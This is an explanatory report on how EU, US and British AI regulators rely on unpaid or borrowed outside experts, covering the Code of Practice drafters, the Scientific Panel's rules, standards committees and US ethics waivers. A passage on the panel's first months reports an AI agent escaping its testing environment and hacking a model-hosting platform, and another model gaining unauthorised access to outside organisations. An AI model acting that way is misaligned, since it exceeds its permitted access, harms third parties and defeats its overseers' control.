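# How AI regulators with few technical staff rely on unpaid outside experts

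## Why AI regulators turn to outside experts

Thirteen outside experts drafted the European Union's 2025 rulebook for the most advanced AI models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the EU did not pay them. Governments set up their first bodies to oversee such models only in 2023 and 2024. Most of the people who know how developers build and test the models work for the developers, universities or non-profits, and few have moved into government. Officials therefore ask outsiders for help, and much of that help is unpaid. Drug and environmental regulators have worked this way for decades, and most of the concerns about the practice predate AI.

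*Volunteered expertise* is technical work or advice that a public body receives without paying for it, whether or not an employer or donor pays the expert. Drafting the Code is an example. A professor who writes such a text during working hours still draws a salary, but not from the body that will use the text.

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a private interest could improperly influence how someone performs a public duty, whether or not it does. A researcher who owns shares in an AI developer and advises on which safety tests that developer must run has a conflict of interest, even if a colleague without shares would have given the same advice. A *tied expert* is an adviser with a financial or employment link to an organisation that the advice affects.

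*Epistemic dependence* means having to accept a claim on an expert's word because one cannot check the grounds for it. An official depends on a developer in this way if it tells her that its new model cannot help anyone build a weapon and she has neither the model nor the staff to test it. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in spring 2026 that this is nearly the norm in the United States, because competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about their models secret and policymakers get only rare, sanitised briefings.

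*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics of the US government's AI testing centre similarly fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith. Officials who learn about a technology only from the companies that sell it may come to see its problems as the companies do, which is why dependence on outside experts and capture are often discussed together.

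### Who has legal powers and who does not

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power today's chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets these requests as the end of a grace period.

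The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no regulatory powers. It tests models from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The government renamed CAISI in autumn 2026, and recent news reports call it CAISSI, for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry and also lacks regulatory powers. No company has to act on either body's findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses in the American case.

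Both therefore work by agreement. AISI tested Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, before their launch. A minister mentioned this in a parliamentary debate in June 2026, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records. Another speaker in the debate called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches.

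The AI Office has to write rules and orders that will hold up when a company contests them, so it needs people who can draft them and whose technical judgement can withstand a challenge. A testing body, by contrast, has to stay on good enough terms with developers to get access to their models, and it would still depend on them if it hired many more engineers.

### Staff, budgets and pay

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, but all of them may be correct because they count different things. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament around June 2026 that the Office as a whole employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40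 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

But the Office also promotes AI research and innovation, and only two of its units do most of the enforcing, one for regulation and compliance and the other for safety. Together they had 71 people at the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan's count of 36, from the same week, covers only the safety unit. It is slightly lower than Virkkunen's figure and the "about 40" that the New York Times gave in September and Uuk repeats in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Vacancies or a different cut-off date could explain the small gap.

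The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts depend on a budget still under negotiation and come with one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. Not all of them are technical, and the Commission also invites lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to apply. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported instead that the Office was expanding with "an additional 38 people". That number probably refers either to the posts planned for 2027 or to people already in the safety unit, so it should not be added to the 71.

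The Office's past hiring gives some reason for caution about the new posts. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Around the end of that year Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. In November 2025 the Office was planning to hire another 53, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025). By mid-2026 it had roughly the number of staff announced for June 2024.

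AISI is larger, although it has no law to enforce and can only ask companies to cooperate. It employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI now says it has more than 100 technical staff, more than twice the number of people in the AI Office's entire safety unit. The best available guide to CAISI's size is Transformer's report in summer 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff. If AISI's total had changed little since August 2025, CAISI had at most about 80 people.

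There are two figures for CAISI's budget because only one includes a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, and half of that brings the year's money to about $15 million, according to IFP. AISI has £66 million per financial year, or close to $89 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. ABC News leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer includes it and puts AISI's at almost six times CAISI's.

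In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Comparing that sum with the £66 million requires knowing how many years it covers. The same caution applies to the only budget figure for the AI Office, €46.5 million (about $55 million). Transformer took that figure in 2025 from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the £100 million that AISI had at its start, so it may well be a start-up sum rather than a yearly one.

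These numbers are small relative to the duties. The AI Office has well over 100 separate responsibilities, by Transformer's count, from checking that companies comply with the Code to imposing fines. Voss thought that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, nearly three times what they have. CAISI's duties, which come mainly from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, are to bring AI expertise into government, develop tests and standards, monitor what American and foreign models can do, and share the findings with other agencies, industry and international standards bodies. IFP estimated that doing all of this would cost $84 million a year, and a bare version $26 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million.

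IFP made that estimate while arguing for more money, and it checked its staffing assumptions against AISI's, so the closeness of $84 million to AISI's budget doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Even so, CAISI's $15 million falls well short of the bare version. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap evaluations can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

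Pay is another obstacle to hiring technical staff. AI Office job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, according to Transformer. Somebody leaving a million-dollar package for the top of the Office's range would take a pay cut of nearly 90% before tax. The European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer, mentions expatriation and family allowances for some recruits, but these do not close the gap. For CAISI, IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and thought that senior researchers would need more. It estimated that each employee would cost about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's entire $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for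 computing. AISI has more freedom because it can pay above normal civil service rates.

### What outsiders contribute and who bears the cost

Some outside experts draft text for regulators, as the experts who wrote the Code did. When the drafting is unpaid, either the expert gives up her evenings, or her university or other employer gives up some of her working hours.

Advising a regulator is a lighter commitment than joining its staff. The AI Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on an Advisory Forum whose members, according to the European Commission, come from industry, start-ups, academia, think tanks and civil society. In November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs: a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaigning non-profit, and the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company. Uuk (2026), in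 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that one represents non-commercial views and the other commercial ones. Both have full-time jobs elsewhere, so any advisory work the Commission does not pay for takes up their employers' time or their own. If the employer is a non-profit, a donor may be funding the salary.

Model testing needs more people and equipment. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions measure how far an AI model helps a novice with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale ran about 30 leading models on them. The government picked chemistry as the subject. Scale and CAISI worked under a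 cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal agency to contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not to pay its partner. Scale therefore did its work under the agreement at its own expense, unless a separate contract covered it.

In a secondment, an employer lends out a member of staff for a fixed period. IFP lists two American routes. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some other outside bodies can lend people to federal agencies. Other agencies can also lend staff to CAISI without reimbursement, though the taxpayer still pays through the lending agency's budget. IFP regards both routes as stopgaps that could not sustain even the bare version of CAISI. It also wants Congress to create a NIST foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropists could fund fellowships and joint projects. Some of the donors paying for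 people to work with the government on AI would then be companies whose models CAISI tests.

Only developers can donate access to their own models. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at carrying out cyberattacks. The largest gift of this kind is to the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, not to AISI. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The credits presumably cost the two companies less than their face value, but they still leave the laboratory reliant on two suppliers.

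Companies are fairly open about why they help. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the firm wants to "help the government get smarter on AI", and that it could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Scale sells testing, so both motives are plausible. Individual experts have other reasons, including worry about the technology, professional standing, curiosity, and the chance to shape rules for a whole industry. An employer that gives up months of someone's time usually cares how those rules turn out. Developers will have to comply with them, and many safety organisations (non-profits and companies, other than developers, that work on risks from advanced AI) exist partly to make them stricter.

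## Unpaid experts in the European Union's AI regulation

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The AI Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act states all these duties in general terms. It does not specify which tests to run or how much security is enough, and the Commission has turned to outsiders to help fill in these details.

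### The volunteers who wrote the Code of Practice

Article 56 of the Act requires the European AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice. The Office began looking for people to write the code in the summer of 2024, about two months after it started work. Its *Call for expression of interest*, which closed on 25 August, invited academics and other independent experts to "volunteer" as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group would deal with transparency and copyright. The other three would cover how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it, and how companies should manage it internally. Chairs could expect weekly work and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, and the Office said it would not pay them.

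The Office chose among the applicants by expertise, ability to run large discussions, and independence. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interest related to the Code when they applied. The 13 people it appointed came from the EU, the United States and Canada, according to RightsTech's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (2024). They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI. Three members of the European Parliament had raised doubts beforehand about the timing and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

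The independence test covered only the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code. People with an obvious stake could join the plenary, the assembly that commented on the drafts. The European Commission reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the plenary's first online meeting on 30 September 2024. They came from model providers, companies that build on those models, campaign groups, rightsholders' organisations and universities. Companies had to show that they had or planned operations in the EU, while academics took part as individuals and could live anywhere. The Office did not pay any of them, although many presumably attended on an employer's time.

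In each round of drafting, the chairs wrote a text, the working groups discussed it online, participants had two weeks to send written comments, and the chairs rewrote it. They started from 427 responses to a public consultation, according to the AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written responses. The second followed on 19 December, so the volunteers had five weeks to hold the meetings, read the comments and rewrite a text meant for the world's largest AI companies.

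The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, after another 336 responses. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it had two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office had meant to finish in April, but the Commission received the final Code on 10 July, so the chairs worked for more than nine months instead of about seven.

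The AI Office described the chairs' main task as synthesising what others submitted, and it wanted the final text to reflect the submissions "as far as possible". But AI companies and campaign groups asked for incompatible things, so someone had to choose between them. Lawyers noticed early on that the chairs were doing more than summarising. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), the first draft introduced obligations that the Act does not include. The AI Office oversaw the process, though, and the Commission and the member states could still reject the result.

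#### Workshops for model providers

Companies that would have to follow the Code had an extra way to reach its authors. In each round, the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, on top of their places in the plenary. It held the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission later said the draft was based on that workshop and the public consultation.

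The European Commission announced that workshop discussions would follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Everyone else in the plenary received "high-level" minutes. The Office justified the workshops on the grounds that providers are the Code's main addressees. The workshops also make practical sense, because a rule that requires a test nobody can run is useless, and often only the developer knows whether a test is feasible. But outsiders could not trace a change in the text to the company that had asked for it. For the last round, in spring 2025, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on other firms' models. Campaign groups still complained that the big technology companies had better access, which the Commission denied.

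#### Paid support for unpaid authors

The AI Office expected a contractor to help the chairs with logistics and administration, such as consolidating comments and coordinating participants. It gave the contract to two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, and to the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes their role more broadly, as outside expertise in support of the drafting. The two descriptions may overlap in practice, because anyone who condenses 354 sets of comments for 13 people to read has to decide which points to keep. It is odd that the people who organised the comments were paid while the people who wrote the rules were not.

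#### What the Code does in law

The Code is voluntary. After its publication, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate for its purpose. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that take another route. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that signatories get no *presumption of conformity*, which would mean that the law treats them as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, similarly says in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

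Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code anyway. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and convince the AI Office in some other way that they comply. The Office will probably compare whatever they offer with the Code, since it has already accepted that detailed standard.

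The 13 volunteers therefore had far more influence than ordinary advisers, who comment on a text someone else has written. They also saved the Commission a good deal of work. If the volunteers had not finished the Code, or the Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own common rules, which its staff would have had to write. According to the European Parliament, the AI Office has since used working groups with experts for another code, on the transparency of AI-generated content.

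### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

Sixty experts sit on the Scientific Panel, more people than work in the AI Office's safety unit. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its detailed rules. Members advise the Office on which models carry systemic risk and how to evaluate them. They can also warn the Office about particular models and help national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law.

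Experts applied as individuals and cannot send a deputy. They needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Applications closed on 14 September 2025. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Experts serve renewable two-year terms.

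At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which share the EU's single market. That leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for everyone else. Each EU country and each of the other three should have at least one member if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three.

The European Commission's published list is close to the limit, with 49 members from these countries and 11 from elsewhere. All 27 EU states have at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The United States, Britain and Canada have two each. The quota is based on nationality rather than workplace, so an Austrian researcher in California counts towards the European share. This makes the quota less restrictive, but the Commission still could not simply pick the 60 strongest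 applicants. It accepted this in return for having a national of every member state on the panel.

#### The ban on working for AI companies

Article 10 of the regulation contains the main safeguard against experts with ties to AI providers. During her term, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The last clause keeps the rule from excluding everyone who pays for a chatbot, and so has a contract with a provider, but it also means somebody has to decide which contracts are harmless. A professor who spends two days a year testing a company's model for a fee could argue that the money is too small to influence her.

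The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left out the regulation's qualifying words and barred candidates from being employees or contractual partners of any provider, from the day they applied until the end of the term. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everybody, because even a chatbot subscription is a contract with a provider. The Commission presumably did not apply the rule to such subscriptions. The regulation is the binding text, so a member removed over a trivial contract could appeal to its narrower wording.

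The word "provider" also causes difficulty because it is not limited to companies. The Act's definition includes public authorities and any other body that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. A university that did so would be a provider, and its professors would be a provider's employees. Without the qualifying words, even a law professor who had nothing to do with the model would be excluded, but with them she would probably remain eligible.

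The ban does not cover shares in an AI company, a job that ended before the expert applied, a relative's job, or employment at a safety organisation that does not itself provide AI systems. Candidates must instead report relevant links in a declaration of interests, which goes back five years for jobs, consultancy and research funding. If Commission officials judge that a link amounts to a conflict of interest, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as barring her from certain votes or from drafting an opinion. The ban ends with the expert's term, and the regulation imposes no waiting period before a former member can join a developer.

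#### Pay for a few tasks

The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and only if they lead the task as *rapporteur* or assist as a contributor. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors, so three of the 60 members earn a fee from it. The other 57 may attend the meetings, comment on the draft and vote on it without pay, although the Commission reimburses their travel. In its call for experts, the Commission asked members to attend meetings "systematically" and prepare for them. Most members are academics, according to the Commission, and their universities in effect bear much of the cost of their unpaid work.

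The pay rule also gives panel members a financial reason to answer the AI Office's questions rather than raise their own. Members may prepare a warning about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but they receive no fee for it because the Office did not request the work. An expert with a full teaching load would have to give up her own time to do it. Yet unrequested warnings are the panel's main protection against an AI Office that overlooks a problem or prefers not to look for it.

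### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk at EU level. Suppose three members believe that a new model can help amateurs break into power stations. They write up their reasons and evidence, and can ask the chair to arrange a hearing at which companies or other outsiders give evidence. The alert then needs the support of a simple majority of all 60 members, whether or not they vote, so 31 must support it and an abstention normally has the same effect as a vote against.

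The panel's rules of procedure can allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. An alert could then pass even if far fewer than 31 members actively endorsed it, which would help a panel of busy volunteers act quickly.

The AI Office receives the alert through a secure online channel and has two weeks to process it, starting when the alert is complete. The Office can ask for more information before the two weeks start. It then either closes the alert or takes action, for instance by demanding documents from the company or evaluating the model. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures. So 31 experts can force the Office to consider a danger, but the Office decides whether to act on it.

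If experts need a company's internal documents, a rapporteur must ask the AI Office, because the experts cannot demand them themselves. She needs authorisation from at least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members. She must also show that she cannot complete her task without the documents and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The Office again has two weeks to weigh the request against the company's trade secrets, and it may refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the company a formal request for information.

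Even then, only the rapporteur and her contributors may read the information received in response, for a limited time and after she has explained how they will keep it confidential. The other 57 members may have to rely on these three colleagues when voting on a conclusion whose grounds they cannot check themselves. The restriction protects secrets that competitors or attackers would like to have.

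The need for a rapporteur also limits what members can do on their own initiative. The panel's Secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, appoints the rapporteurs. The three members worried about power stations could write an alert from public evidence without permission. To see the developer's own test results, they would need the Secretariat to appoint one of them as rapporteur, then 20 authorisations, and then the Office's consent. The Office must give reasons if it refuses to request the documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert.

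### The panel's first six months

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The panel soon had incidents to consider. Over the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

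The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, opened the meeting and told members that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later she said in Dublin that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

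The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has since contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. This is the clearest sign so far that the panel affects enforcement. The panel seems to have done this without the formal procedure, since adding questions to the Office's own requests takes no vote and the Commission mentions no qualified alert. The panel can give this kind of advice quickly, but only if the Office wants it.

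Experts can tell the Office what to ask a company about a failed test, but the company may not have to answer. The Act does not apply to models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority.

The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nearly six months after their appointment, they were still deciding what to work on in most of these areas. That is not especially slow for part-time advisers from more than 30 countries, but AI developers can release several models in that time.

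### The Advisory Forum

The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the day it announced the panel. Forum members do not have to be independent of the AI industry. Standardisation bodies and the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights also have permanent places, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, cites the Commission for a total of 174 members. That number may be unreliable, because the same page gives a date for the panel's announcement that is about two weeks too late.

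The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act, including standards and practical problems of implementation. It first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected its co-chairs and adopted rules of procedure. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) or AI agents.

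The Commission's announcements mention no fee for Forum members, who also have no power comparable to the panel's power to issue an alert. Members tell the Commission how a rule would affect a start-up or a rights group, and their ties to interested organisations help qualify them for that role. The Commission knows whose view it is hearing and can discount it accordingly.

### JTC 21, where companies send their own staff

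Some of the most consequential technical writing for the AI Act takes place outside the Commission, in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI run by two private European standardisation organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The committee drafts *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that companies can follow to comply with EU law. The AI Office explained in its call for the Code that a provider that complies with such a standard should get the presumption of conformity, once the Office has assessed the standard as suitable. Signatories of the Code do not get this presumption, so the same provision can be worth more to a company in a harmonised standard than in the Code.

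Companies supply much of the expertise. In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%, while 9% came from civil society organisations. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four people on the committee, and Amazon had two. Members sit in national delegations, and Microsoft employees regularly headed those of Germany, Ireland and Britain.

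These January 2025 figures come from a campaign group and cover only the members it could identify. A head count is also weak evidence of who influences decisions. The group found similar proportions in the national committees that contribute to JTC 21, where corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France, 58% in the Netherlands and 50% in Britain. A multinational can place staff in several of these committees and push for the same wording in each. Few non-profits can afford to send even one person to years of technical meetings.

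Workable standards would be hard to write without these companies, because they build the systems and know how to test them. But the EU's independence rules are strictest for the experts with the least power. Members of the Scientific Panel may not work for an AI provider, and the AI Office can ignore their advice. A Microsoft employee on JTC 21, by contrast, can help write a standard that regulators will later use to judge Microsoft's products, as long as the committee agrees and the standard passes its assessment.

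Everybody knows who pays her, but it is harder to tell who pays consultants. People interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory described experts on JTC 21 who seemed unconnected but kept supporting the same point. It emerged only after further digging that they were all working for the same big technology companies.

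## Unpaid and borrowed experts in the United States and Britain

The European Commission could ask experts to volunteer for the Code of Practice, but an American agency that did so without further paperwork would break the law. The Antideficiency Act, which is mainly meant to stop agencies from spending money that Congress has not given them, also forbids federal officials to accept "voluntary services". The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, has an exception for emergencies that endanger life or property, but not for routine work that an agency could suspend without imminent danger. An AI agency could hardly rely on the exception for regular model testing.

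The ban exists because people who work for nothing may later ask for wages, and the agency would then owe money that Congress never approved. *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, shows how strictly the ban applies. Four people worked unpaid for the Treasury's international office for four to fourteen months in 2010 and 2011. Three wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury argued that all four had waived their pay orally. GAO insisted on a written agreement, signed before the work starts, in which the person states that she expects no payment and gives up any later claim to it.

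With that document an agency can accept the work, unless a statute fixes the pay for the job, since nobody can waive such pay. An agency can also sign a "no-cost contract", under which the contractor expects no money. GAO warned agencies that they must still avoid conflicts of interest, and that only federal employees may perform some government functions. A volunteer could probably help test a model, but not decide whether its developer may export it.

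### How American agencies bring in outsiders

An agency that wants an outsider's regular help can appoint her as a *special government employee*, someone who serves the government temporarily, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. A professor who advises an agency one day a week uses 52 of those days a year. Unpaid days count too if she does more than trivial work, according to a letter from eight members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2025). Her university or company may keep paying her for the time she spends on government work, which could be a crime if she were an ordinary federal employee.

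A federal agency that wants advice from a group usually has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The agency must give the committee a charter, balance the viewpoints on it, announce its meetings and open most of them to the public. Members often serve unpaid. For example, members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology receive travel expenses but no pay under a January 2025 executive order (White House, 2025). In March 2026 the White House announced the council's first 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Deseret News, 2026).

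Other arrangements bring people into an agency's offices and laboratories. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, hosts *guest researchers*, who work alongside its staff while their home institution, such as a university or company, usually keeps paying them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and certain other outside bodies, but not companies, can lend staff to an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. Borrowed staff must obey the same conflict-of-interest law as federal employees.

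Companies can instead join a research consortium. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement, as Scale AI did with CAISI, and works at its own expense. Its engineers do not become federal employees, so they do not need to waive federal pay and are not subject to federal employee ethics laws. This is the easiest way for a company to contribute, but it has the weakest legal safeguards against conflicts of interest.

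### Employees and representatives on the same committee

Members of the same advisory committee can do the same work under very different rules. A member may be a special government employee, whom the agency has chosen for her own judgement, or a representative, who speaks for a group with a stake in the outcome, such as an industry or a patients' association.

Section 208 of the federal criminal code applies to special government employees but not to representatives. A special government employee commits a crime by participating personally and substantially in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their spouse, minor child or employer.

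Suppose a committee advises NIST on which safety tests AI developers should run, and one member is an engineer at OpenAI. As a special government employee, she would have to step out of the discussion or get a waiver, because the tests would cost her employer money. As a representative of AI developers, she could argue for the cheapest tests and vote for them. The difference makes sense because the other members expect independent judgement from a special government employee, whereas they know a representative is speaking for her industry and can discount what she says, much as the Commission can with members of its Advisory Forum.

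GAO found in 2004 that some agencies had wrongly appointed members as representatives when they wanted the members' own expertise, so those members did not go through conflict-of-interest checks. If Huang sits on the President's science council as a special government employee, he needs a waiver before he can advise on chip policy that affects Nvidia, but he does not need one if he sits as a representative of the chip industry.

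Officials can grant a waiver if they find that the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the person's work. For special government employees on advisory committees, they can also grant one if the need for the person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. Drug regulators have long used this second kind of waiver, but the best-known waivers in AI policy are of the first kind and went to a White House adviser.

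### David Sacks at the White House

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft Ventures, his investment firm, so he became an unpaid special government employee. He helped write the AI Action Plan that gave CAISI most of its duties, and worked to remove restrictions on sales of American AI chips abroad.

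The White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The Lever quotes the first, which covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. These are matters that affect a whole industry, such as regulations, rather than a single company, such as a contract. The White House said Sacks had sold or was selling more than 99% of the holdings that could raise a concern, including stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. It said what remained was "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

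The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) disputed that picture. Its reporters went through Sacks's financial disclosures and counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with links to AI. His filings classed 438 of these as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products and 41 had "AI" in their names. One waiver listed the data company Palantir as "software as a service", while Palantir's website promoted "A.I.-Powered Automation". The White House had acknowledged in a waiver that many of the software companies would probably use AI in future.

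Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him a great deal of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His spokeswoman told the New York Times that the office had decided which types of AI company he should sell and which he could keep, and that none of his holdings had benefited from a large chip deal he negotiated with the United Arab Emirates. The office's approval carries less weight because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

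Whether the waivers were justified depends on how much Sacks's remaining stakes are worth. The count of 449 does not show this, because a venture capital firm makes many small investments. His public filings omit the values of the stakes and the dates he sold other assets, so outsiders cannot check the White House's conclusion or his claim to have lost money. The count also does not show that the investments changed his advice. An investor who already believed that regulation holds AI back might have recommended the same policies after selling everything. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposes Sacks, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgement.

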